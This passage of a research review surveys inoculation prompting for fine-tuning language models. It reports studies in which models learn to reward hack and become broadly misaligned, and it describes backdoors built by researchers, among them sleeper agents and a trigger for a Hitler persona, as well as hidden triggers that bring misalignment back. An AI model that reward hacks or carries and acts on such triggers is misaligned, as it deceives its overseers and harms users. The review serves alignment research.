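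It could also be fragile. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

The Reddit data consisted of about 24,000 replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five prompts reduced harassment, and the more strongly worded ones reduced it more. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not reduce it. Persuasiveness also rose, but possibly only because the model that judged the replies scored polite ones higher.

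### Irrelevant prompts and test-time instructions

In the coding, maths and Reddit experiments, Wichers and colleagues also trained with irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write any C#. These did much worse than requests for the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues had found the same with their placebo on quite different tasks.

A developer could instead leave the training data unchanged and tell the finished model to behave well. Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with this approach, which they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. On the coding task, every inoculation prompt did better than a test-time instruction asking for a general solution. On the restaurant reviews, even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better than the test-time instruction, and on the Reddit task, four of the five did better. On the maths task, the researchers tried seven ways of warning the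 model at test time that the user might be wrong, and the best of them reduced sycophancy only a little.

Both approaches use the same responses and add one instruction, so comparing them is relevant to the role of training prompts. Asking for the *bad* behaviour during training helped more than asking for the good behaviour at test time.

A developer can choose an inoculation prompt without training on every candidate by measuring how strongly each one produces the unwanted trait in the original model. The correlation between that strength and the prompt's later effectiveness was 0.57 for sycophancy and for Mixtral's coding, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. The method failed for Qwen-2-7B on coding, where the prompts worked in training even though none of them made the original model hack.

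### Side effects of inoculation

Inoculation can also stop a model from learning a wanted trait that resembles the unwanted one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, with an instruction in the prompt to be brief. The model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they trained it on responses that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful, it failed to learn either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction to be playful was partly an instruction to be empathetic.

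Real datasets also contain many examples without the fault a developer is worried about. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they added inoculation prompts to entirely clean data. This is surprising, since the model was learning to ignore part of its instructions. It did get worse at following instructions in general on the Reddit data, but not on the coding data.

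After training with inoculation, two of the six models tested were more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a user asked for it. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with other harmful requests. Preliminary experiments on coding and harassment suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The developer also has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance to write a prompt that asks for it.

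Inoculated models still learn the trait. Tan and colleagues easily brought back misalignment in their inoculated insecure-code models with the system prompt "You are evil". That might be partly obedience, but "You write secure code", which doesn't call for bad behavior, also brought some of it back. Dubiński and colleagues, and Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, have since studied which prompts uncover such hidden misalignment. The low rates on standard questions are therefore evidence about where the trait appears, but they can't establish that it is absent.

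### Inoculation in Claude's training

Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task. Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack in production training environments. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the basic effect in a simple open-source environment.

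Unlike in SFT on fixed responses, the model here sees the added prompt while writing its attempts, so the prompt can change what it writes as well as what it learns from the result. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a version closer to the experiments above. They took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was okay, and used the results for SFT. The model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it worked as an agent.

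That failure is a reason for caution about the SFT successes, which mostly come from simple datasets. The LessWrong post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports a similar failure with a dataset of realistic reward hacks, which had caused deeper misalignment than the standard datasets. None of the inoculation prompts tested cleanly reduced that misalignment.

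## Why a changed training prompt changes what is learned

An inoculation prompt instructs a model to show a trait during training, and the trained model then shows less of that trait when the prompt is removed. There are three main explanations for this.

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. favour the explanation that a prompt asking for a behaviour reduces the pressure on the model to change when it is trained on that behaviour. For example, if the prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, Spanish responses are already likely, so training on them changes the model very little.

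Another explanation, *innocent meaning*, is that a prompt can make bad behaviour look less malicious, as the teaching requests did for insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets imply a malicious assistant, and that training on them shifts the model's general character towards malice. A prompt that accounts for the malice could prevent this shift. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic similarly recommended accurately telling models about their training, including that developers expect them to exploit flawed tasks.

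Under the third explanation, *conditionalization*, the model may tie everything it learns to whatever fixed text appears in the training prompts, so the trait disappears when that text is absent. If so, unrelated text, such as a fact about honey, would work as well as a request for the trait.

All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If reduced pressure fully explains the effect, a prompt should work only if it makes the training responses more likely, and it should suppress only the traits it brings out. If conditionalization fully explains it, irrelevant prompts should work too, and they should suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones. If the prompt must give the trait an innocent meaning, a method that brings out the trait without giving any reason for it should fail.

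### Reduced pressure as an equation

Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect of reduced pressure mathematically. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the original model shows a trait, and $T_1$ how strongly it does after training with an inoculation instruction $s$. They assume that training continues until the model, when given $s$, shows the trait as strongly as the training data do, a level they call $T^*$. Under the instruction, the trait therefore changes by $T^* - T_0(s)$. Some fraction $k$ of that change carries over to ordinary prompts:

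$$T_1(\text{ordinary}) - T_0(\text{ordinary}) = k\,\big[\,T^* - T_0(s)\,\big]$$

Suppose the training data score 90 out of 100 for a trait, while the original model scores 10 under ordinary prompts and 80 under the instruction. If $k = 1$, training with the instruction raises the score under ordinary prompts by only 10 points, to 20, while training without it raises the score to 90. If the instruction brings out more of the trait than the data contain, the right-hand side is negative and the trait should fall below its original level. Wichers and colleagues saw one such case.

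The equation implies the paper's rule for choosing prompts: the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted trait before training, the better it should inoculate against that trait. The ideal instruction would bring out the unwanted trait but not the wanted one. Even then, a small $k$ is a problem because little of the wanted trait will carry over to ordinary prompts.

To measure $k$, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 responses that each showed two traits. They then rated the model on eight traits, including brevity and scepticism, with and without the instruction. Across 32 comparisons, $k$ was consistently close to 1 but a little lower where the change was large. Nearly everything the model learned under the instruction carried over to ordinary prompts, so there was little conditionalization in this experiment.

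Grant and colleagues tested the idea of reduced pressure more directly by measuring the loss on malicious training responses before training. The average loss per response token was 3.70 with no added prompt, 3.36 with prompts that requested evil behaviour, and 3.83 with neutral prompts. Tan and colleagues tracked the probability of different responses during training on capitalized Spanish. When they inoculated against Spanish, capitalized English quickly became very likely under a neutral prompt, while the probability of ordinary Spanish soon levelled off. This is evidence against simple conditionalization, which would have held back both traits.

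The rule for choosing prompts has exceptions. Three instructions brought out a lot of sycophancy in the original model but did not inoculate well against it. Putting an example of a hacked solution in the prompt never made Mixtral hack but inoculated it well. One possible reason is that the researchers measured how often the behaviour appeared in sampled responses. A prompt could make a hack a hundred times more likely and still leave it too rare to show up in a sample.

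Reducing the pressure to learn a behavior also cannot teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about users who state something false, since a good response has to reject the claim and give the right answer. On a rebuilt version of the common-divisor task, inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

### An illustration with one trait and one prefix

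A toy model illustrates how reduced pressure and conditionalization can work together. Its numbers are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a fixed prefix appears in every training prompt. The log-odds of the trait, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are $b + w$ when the prefix is present and $b$ when it is absent. Here $b$ is the model's general tendency to show the trait, and $w$ is what the prefix adds. Because the training loss depends only on the sum $b + w$, gradient descent changes $b$ and $w$ by equal amounts. Training stops when the log-odds reach 4, a probability of about 98%.

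| Prefix in training | Before training | After training | Trait without the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $b=-4$ | $b=4$ | 98% |
| Irrelevant | $b=-4,\ w=0$ | $b=0,\ w=4$ | 50% |
| Inoculation | $b=-4,\ w=6$ | $b=-3,\ w=7$ | 4.7% |

With the irrelevant prefix, the log-odds start at −4 and have to rise by 8. Half of that rise goes into $w$, which has no effect once the prefix is gone. This effect, called conditionalization, nearly halves the trait even though the prefix is irrelevant. The inoculation prefix raises the log-odds to 2 before training, so they only have to rise by 2 more, and $b$ rises by 1.

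The toy model is the equation from Wichers and colleagues with $k = \tfrac12$, applied to log-odds. If training could change only $b$, $k$ would be 1. The irrelevant prefix would then leave the trait at 98%, and the inoculation prefix at about 12%.

The same responses may also contain a wanted trait. The inoculation prefix doesn't bring out this trait, so for this trait it acts as an irrelevant prefix, and the trait ends up at 50% instead of 98%. A developer could try to avoid this by varying the prefix. With $n$ unrelated prefixes used equally often, every example changes the general tendency $b$, but only one in $n$ changes any particular $w$, so $b$ accounts for $\frac{n}{n+1}$ of the required change. With thousands of prefixes, the wanted trait returns to about 98%, while the unwanted trait rises only from 4.7% to about 12%.

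The first-order rule for how a training step spreads has two factors, the prediction gap and the similarity between the training and test prompts. Reduced pressure also corresponds to the first factor, since an inoculation prompt shrinks the prediction gap, and conditionalization to the second, since any added text can make the training prompt less like the test prompt.

### Irrelevant prompts in seven setups

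The strongest evidence for conditionalization comes from *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026). Riché and Warncke rebuilt seven setups from the two original inoculation papers and added two comparisons. One used irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. The other replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings or, for small datasets, with enough rephrasings that each was used at most twice.

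The table gives their own ratings of the evidence for each effect.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some trait | Fixed inoculation prompt suppresses the wanted trait too | Rephrasing brings the wanted trait back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
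| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems with hacked tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In one experiment, the training responses were playful and in French, and the inoculation prompt asked for a playful response. The model learned neither trait well when the prompt's wording was fixed. With thousands of rephrasings of the prompt, it recovered most of the French but became only slightly more playful, which is roughly what we would expect from the toy model.

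In most of the other setups, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait too. It removed all of the reduction in emergent misalignment for insecure code and most of it for reward hacks. This suggests that much of the original protection depended on repeating the same words. However, Riché and Warncke warn that rephrasing may also weaken genuine inoculation by making the model learn to connect the prompt with the unwanted trait more slowly, so the comparison can't separate the two effects precisely.

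Even switching between two ordinary system prompts after training reduced misalignment. A model trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt was significantly less misaligned when tested with "You are a helpful assistant." than a model trained and tested with the same "You are a helpful assistant." prompt. Adding an inoculation prompt also makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts, so an experimenter could mistake the effect of that difference for inoculation.

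Conditionalization can't explain all of these results either. On the capitalized Spanish data, irrelevant prompts didn't suppress either trait in general conversation and even made both spread somewhat better, which Riché and Warncke found surprising. In some other setups, an irrelevant prompt reduced broad misalignment but had much less effect on the narrow behaviour in the data. One unconfirmed suggestion in the discussion of their results is that broad misalignment is only a by-product of the training, and that by-products may weaken first when the test prompt looks different.

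### Prompts that leave nothing to learn

Riché and Warncke also identify a separate problem, which they call the optimal policy confound. A prompt that asks for harmful medical advice describes everything the bad medical data teach. If the original model follows the prompt well, its loss is already low, so training hardly changes it. The model will show little misalignment afterwards, but only because it has learned little of anything.

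This is an extreme case of reduced pressure, and it defeats the purpose of inoculation, which is to teach a model one trait without another. It may explain part of their result on insecure code, where a prompt describing the code reduced misalignment but a prompt about misalignment in general did not. Tan and colleagues had found that both kinds of prompt worked on GPT-4.1, so the outcome also seems to depend on the model.

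These results have other limitations. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and one training run for each data point, and many of their pairs of traits are correlated. In the medical setup, they measured the wanted behaviour on the training examples themselves. In their version of the experiment with toxic replies, the model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness before training, compared with about 0.08 in the earlier paper, so training reduced persuasiveness where it had previously increased it.

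They think the original findings are right in direction, and that when inoculation works well, it mainly involves a real effect on the unwanted trait. They could not determine how much of the published effect comes from conditionalization, and the amount seems to vary a great deal between setups.

### Why one prompt blocks so much

Grant and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts gave much less protection than in the toy model. When they trained on malicious responses, a single prompt with a random sentence left the evil score at 97% of its level after ordinary training, and a neutral instruction left it at 95%. In the toy model, an irrelevant prefix would have nearly halved the score.

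Part of the disagreement disappears when the test prompt changes more. Grant and colleagues normally tested models with the same system prompt used in training, removing only the added text. When they also changed the system prompt, the inoculated model's evil score fell from about 32 to 1.2, while the score of the model trained without inoculation fell by only about 7 points from 92. Some of the inoculated model's remaining evil behaviour therefore depended on the training context, and the standard test was too similar to that context to show it.

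The test method may also explain why Wichers and colleagues measured a $k$ near 1 in an experiment much like the one with French and playful responses. Their ordinary test prompts still ended with a request to "Write a response" and so differed from the training prompts by only a word or so. Riché and Warncke found that suppression became complete when they removed a similar neutral request. They also used about six times as much data, and found that in this setup the suppression from mismatched prompts grew with dataset size.

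One experiment by Grant and colleagues is harder to explain. They converted their malicious responses to capital letters, so that the data taught both an unwanted trait and a harmless one. The table shows how much of each trait the model still learned with an added prompt, as a percentage of what it learned without one.

| Added training prompt | Evil behaviour | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| One request for evil | 2% | 2% |
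| One request for capitals | 18% | 2% |
| Three requests for evil, varied between examples | 35% | 51% |
| Three requests for capitals, varied between examples | 80% | 1% |
| One neutral instruction | 97% | 94–98% |

Adding a request for capital letters to the training prompt blocked most of the evil behaviour, even though the request didn't mention evil. Reduced pressure to learn capitalization wouldn't explain this alone. Nor would the model learning to produce the behaviour only when some fixed text is present, since neutral instructions did almost nothing.

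Riché and Warncke's account of inoculation as an *uneven* conditionalization comes closest to explaining why a changed training prompt changes what is learned. A relevant prompt already has some connection with the responses, which training can strengthen quickly. Once that connection is strong, the model may also associate the other traits in the responses with the prompt. An irrelevant prompt lacks this initial connection. The account is plausible, but the experiments do not show the process directly.

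How much spillover occurs also depends on the training recipe. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, which trains a smaller adapter for a single pass through the data, 79% of the evil behaviour remained when the training prompt requested capitals, and 39% of the capitals remained when it requested evil. This helps explain why inoculation looked much more selective in their experiments.

Varying the training prompt raised the evil score far more than the toy model would predict. On the ordinary malicious data, the score was 1.7 after training with one prompt, about 32 with three and 76 with ten. The corresponding probabilities in the toy model would also rise, but only from about 5% to 8% and then 10%.

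Larger sets of prompts can work less well than single prompts even when the sets contain no weak prompts. In a parallel experiment on sycophancy, each of nine prompts worked well alone, leaving an average score of 5.6 compared with 94.1 after ordinary training. Sets of three to five prompts left scores of 41 to 80. At the start of training, the push along the trait's direction inside the model was about the same for a set as for its individual prompts. Grant and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from repeating the same prompt over many training steps, but they don't have a full explanation.

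### Inoculation without any text

If inoculation depended on giving the unwanted behaviour an innocent meaning, it should need words that supply that meaning. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. They trained this trait adapter on responses that showed only the unwanted trait. They then attached it to the original model, froze it, and trained a separate task adapter on the main data. For deployment, they removed the trait adapter and kept the task adapter.

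One of the nine setups aimed to teach a model French without causing emergent misalignment. The main data were French translations of dangerous advice about extreme sports. The trait adapter was trained on ordinary conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be badly misaligned. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt and kept a similar amount of French.

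The trait adapter contains no statement that the behaviour is acceptable and no other information about the situation. Its success is good evidence that inoculation doesn't require an innocent explanation, though such explanations may still help when the inoculation comes from a prompt.

Results from two control adapters also support the reduced-pressure explanation. A random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as no adapter. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, but it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the matching adapter did. The matching adapter also lowered the initial loss on the main data. Riché and colleagues suggest that the unrelated adapter's effect may come from conditionalization on the adapter's presence.

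Trait adapters also worked for traits that prompts could not reliably bring out. In one experiment, every training response was in French but encoded with a cipher that the original model couldn't use. With an adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training included no unencoded French. An inoculation prompt did not prevent it from learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech, which prompting failed to do, in a model that refused to produce it on request. These results are what we would expect if inoculation depends on bringing out the trait.

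On average across the nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more than prompts did but preserved wanted traits less well. Two variants with adjustable strength preserved wanted traits better than the basic adapter but suppressed unwanted ones somewhat less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any advantage over prompting is uncertain.

Riché and colleagues propose two reasons why adapters might work better than prompts. Adapters can bring out a trait more strongly. The task adapter may also learn some of the unwanted behaviour in a form that depends on the trait adapter, so that behaviour stops when they remove the trait adapter. This dependence is a kind of conditionalization, but no user can restore the trait adapter with a prompt. The second reason fits their finding that the basic adapter left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did.

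Preventative steering is another method that uses no text. During training, a developer adds a fixed vector for the unwanted trait to the model's internal activations, and removes it afterwards. Grant and colleagues found that steering protects the model even at strengths that raise the loss on the training responses, from 3.70 to 3.97 in their main experiment. Protection therefore doesn't require a lower loss.

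This counts against a simple version of reduced pressure, but it doesn't refute the equation from Wichers and colleagues. A strong vector may push the model beyond the level of the trait in the data, which makes the responses less likely, so training pushes the trait back down. This would also explain why steering can remove a trait that a model already has. When a moderately evil model with a score of 34.3 was trained further on evil data with steering, its score fell to 2.1. Single inoculation prompts lowered the score by 8.7 points on average, and nearly half of that drop also occurred without them. The data was already likely under this model, so a prompt had little pressure left to remove.

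### Prompts that push the other way

If asking for a trait during training makes the model learn it less, asking for the opposite should make the model learn it more. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026), in *Research note on window shifting training*, tested this with response length. Length is a useful test case because it is morally neutral and a prompt can ask for different amounts of it.

One experiment used six groups of prompt prefixes, ranging from "Respond briefly:" to requests for the most detailed answer possible. GPT-4.1 was trained on 500 responses of a given length with one group of prefixes, then tested with all six groups. Training with prefixes that asked for longer responses than the data contained made the model's later responses shorter, and training with prefixes that asked for shorter responses made them longer.

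When the training responses were a quarter as long as those the prefix normally produced, the model's later responses became about half as long on average, so about half the gap carried over on a logarithmic scale. Four other models gave similar results. In the toy model, half the gap also carries over, but this is a built-in assumption, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Reduced pressure explains this pattern better than the alternatives. Conditionalization on a fixed prompt does not explain why a prefix would reverse the direction of the change. But some conditionalization also occurred, since the change was largest when the test prefix matched the training prefix and smaller for prefixes further away on the scale.

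One drawback is that a model trained to give short answers after requests for long ones learns partly to ignore such requests. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how much the average response length varied across the test prefixes, as a ratio of standard deviation to mean. The ratio was 0.81 before training. After training on fairly short responses, it was 0.89 if the training prompts had no prefix, but only 0.29 if they had the prefixes that asked for the longest answers.

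This drawback cancelled the benefit when the goal was the shortest possible answers. When the test prompt asked for brevity, GPT-4.1's answers were 19% shorter than the original model's after training with the best prefix and 20% shorter after training with no prefix. Training with a prefix was clearly worse for the Llama and Qwen models tested, though the researchers suspect that poor training settings were the cause.

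In a more practical test, they found no effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on 100 correct solutions to programming problems, with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged hacking the tests. The prompts had very different effects on the original model, but the trained models all behaved about the same. One possible reason is that the correct examples reduced hacking so much that the prompts had little left to change. Even so, the reduced-pressure explanation would predict some difference, and the regular pattern for length may not hold for traits developers care about more.

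### General prompts in reinforcement learning

In Anthropic's reinforcement-learning experiments, a prompt saying in general terms that hacking was acceptable prevented much of the broader misalignment. In supervised fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues got their best results from prompts that described the specific fault in the data. One proposed explanation for this difference is that the prompt plays a different role in producing the responses in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

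If a generally well-behaved model hacks a task during reinforcement learning after being told in the prompt that hacking is fine, it probably does so because of the prompt. Rewarding the hack should then mostly strengthen the model's tendency to hack when given that prompt, which has no effect once the prompt is removed.

The responses in SFT usually come from a source other than the model being trained, so they may contain faults that the prompt doesn't encourage. For example, if a response insults the user but the added prompt asks only for hacked test cases, the prompt doesn't make the insult more likely. Training still has to raise the insult's probability, which may make the model ruder in general.

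The gradient does not depend on which prompt originally produced a response, so training on the same prompt and response has the same effect whatever their history. The original prompt still matters because it changes the response itself. A model invited to hack will tend to write the kind of hack that the invitation makes likely. A model that hacks after being told *not* to may also write out its decision to break the rule, and training on that reasoning could teach a worse lesson than the hack alone.

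This argument extends the reduced-pressure explanation to a new case without adding a separate mechanism. It fits a failed attempt by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who took finished hacks, added permission to hack to the prompts afterwards, and used the results for SFT. The argument is still a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by keeping only the responses that are already fairly likely under the inoculation prompt and checking whether general prompts then work better in SFT.

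A prompt's effect seems to depend on how well it matches the unwanted trait, more than on how specific it is. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is about as general as a prompt can be, but it suppressed broad misalignment, an equally general trait, in SFT on three datasets. On the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt listing the exact ratings for each kind of review did slightly worse than one that only stated which reviews had higher ratings.

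A prompt's meaning, such as an accurate statement that a hack is acceptable, may also matter more in reinforcement learning than in SFT, where the responses are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model can reason about whether a hack is acceptable before it acts, and training then rewards that reasoning along with the hack. The experiments with adapters and irrelevant prompts all used SFT, so they can't settle whether meaning matters more in reinforcement learning.

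## Training prompts that become triggers

A backdoor is a learned rule of the form "respond this way if the prompt has this feature". The feature is the trigger, and without it the model behaves much as if it had never learned the rule. Attackers can plant backdoors by tampering with training data. Researchers also use triggers in experiments, because a working trigger is direct evidence that a model has stored something about its training prompts.

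This holds even when training masks the prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins in answers to all sorts of requests. Every example began with the same system prompt, such as one describing a playful, nerdy mentor. None of the system prompts mentioned goblins, and the loss covered only the responses. Averaged over three training system prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the system prompt from training and in 0.4% under other system prompts.

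The responses alone can't explain that gap, since they contain no information about which system prompt should produce goblins. The model must have learned to condition the behaviour on the system prompt, even though the prompt was masked in training.

Zhao and colleagues also found where some of this information is located. They replaced a trained model's activations at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn with those of the untrained model, one layer at a time. In models that mentioned goblins only under the training prompt, this removed much of the behaviour. It had little effect on a model trained with "You are a helpful assistant.", which mentioned goblins under other prompts too. That model's behaviour depended more on activations at the start of the assistant's turn, which is the same under every system prompt.

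### Backdoors that researchers built

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then maliciously. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the triggered behaviour could survive later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) built a stranger backdoor. They wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Every question included the same instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of these 90 examples and 3,000 ordinary ones.

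The resulting model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt contained the formatting instruction, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. The instruction has nothing to do with Hitler, so it presumably became the trigger because it distinguished the 90 examples from the rest.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether similar rules form by accident when a developer tries to prevent emergent misalignment. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the usual eight open-ended questions, with and without a cue from the training data.

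| Training data | Model | Plain questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | Up to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
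| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |

In the first experiment, every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. The users' requests were all ordinary. The researchers then asked each test question in a plain version and a sea-related one. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions. The researchers excluded recipes from the count, so the model was not just repeating its training data.

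With 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. The separation was also less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text gives a rate of zero on generic questions, but its appendix reports that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The experiment with insecure code is stronger evidence. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. Increasing the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% raised GPT-4o's rate under this prompt only from 22.3% to 25.0%, and its rate on plain questions stayed under 0.4%. The rate on plain questions had been about 20% with insecure code alone, so adding even a small amount of ordinary chat hid most of the problem from the standard test.

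Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that mixing in benign data mainly reduces the general ones. This makes sense because the ordinary chats show good behaviour under prompts that don't look like coding requests, so the model can fit all the data by misbehaving only when a prompt looks like code. In the toy model of conditionalization, the chats would keep the general tendency small while the tendency tied to the prompt grew.

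Coding cues other than the exact template also raised the rate, though a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less than code templates did. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

Averages hid some odd behaviour on individual questions. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and chance does not explain it.

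### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment might train the model further on good behaviour. For GPT-4o this worked much better than mixing. After training on 10,000 ordinary chats, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs), and most of the ten were to two of the questions.

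The later training nearly eliminated conditional misalignment. A different source of benign data gave similar results. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some conditional misalignment remained even after about 43,000 chats.

### When the added request becomes the trigger

Training prompts that requested the insecure code for teaching had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on this educational dataset, adding a similar framing to each question. In this framing, the user claimed to be preparing class materials for legitimate purposes and said the answer would *not* intentionally contain errors.

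Under this wrapper, GPT-4.1's average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1% over seven training runs, with much higher rates on some questions. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone doesn't produce such answers. It had little effect on GPT-4o, which suggests that the educational dataset did prevent most of the misalignment in that model.

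The GPT-4.1 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a teaching request works only by making the code look innocent. If that were its only effect, the model should behave best when a prompt has a classroom framing.

Inoculated models have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and then tested it under other system prompts. Some harmless prompts brought out misalignment, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant". A prompt that encouraged politically incorrect answers had an especially strong effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code reacted this way to the harmless prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back.

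### Inoculating against a hidden persona

The Hitler persona made a more revealing test because the model already had a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" placed before the training data. Inoculation worked in nine of the ten models they trained. The table shows how often models called themselves Hitler when the test question also contained the formatting instruction.

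| System prompt in the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in models trained without the prompt, but brought it out almost every time in models trained with it. The prompt's ordinary meaning can't explain this difference, because the wording was the same in both cases. The researchers found no unusual behaviour when the formatting instruction was absent, so the inoculated models had in effect learned to show the persona only when the prompt and the instruction appeared together.

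Some instructions that said the opposite of the inoculation prompt, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also worked as triggers. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt did too. The request to be funny is weaker evidence, since it also raised the rate in models trained without inoculation.

Broad misalignment followed the same pattern, but the effect was weaker. Inoculation lowered it from 11% to 6% with no system prompt, but it rose to 13% with the inoculation prompt.

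A different inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much narrower trigger. No model trained with it called itself Hitler without a system prompt, and dropping "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt kept the persona from appearing. The exact wording produced the persona 90% of the time, and so did some close paraphrases. How far a trigger spreads to similar prompts evidently depends on details that nobody can yet predict.

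### Which prompts set off a hidden trait

Similarity to the training prompt's wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will act as triggers. Kwon and colleagues inoculated Qwen2.5 models against five kinds of bad advice and tested them under many system prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious-assistant prompt from training. Some of that increase may come from the model following the prompt's instruction to be malicious.

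Test prompts tended to bring out more misalignment when the model's internal state just before answering was more similar to its average state on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity between the prompts' texts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

The gap was wider when the hidden trait was writing in capitals. The internal measure's correlation was about 0.9 in both models, while text similarity's was weakly negative. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer where the internal measure did best, which inflates its correlation, and a correlation doesn't establish a cause. But the result fits the first-order rule, which also compares prompts in the model's own representation.

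A word related to a marker in the training prompts can be enough to trigger the behavior learned with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested a model with system prompts that left out the made-up marker but included a word close to its meaning. Mentioning "quarantine" raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. The same words had no effect before the model was trained on risky advice.

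Only some training prompts become triggers. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours with 15 different system prompts. The further a prompt moved the original model from its default state, the more the behaviour tended to stay tied to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, when Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant.", it did so just as often under other prompts.

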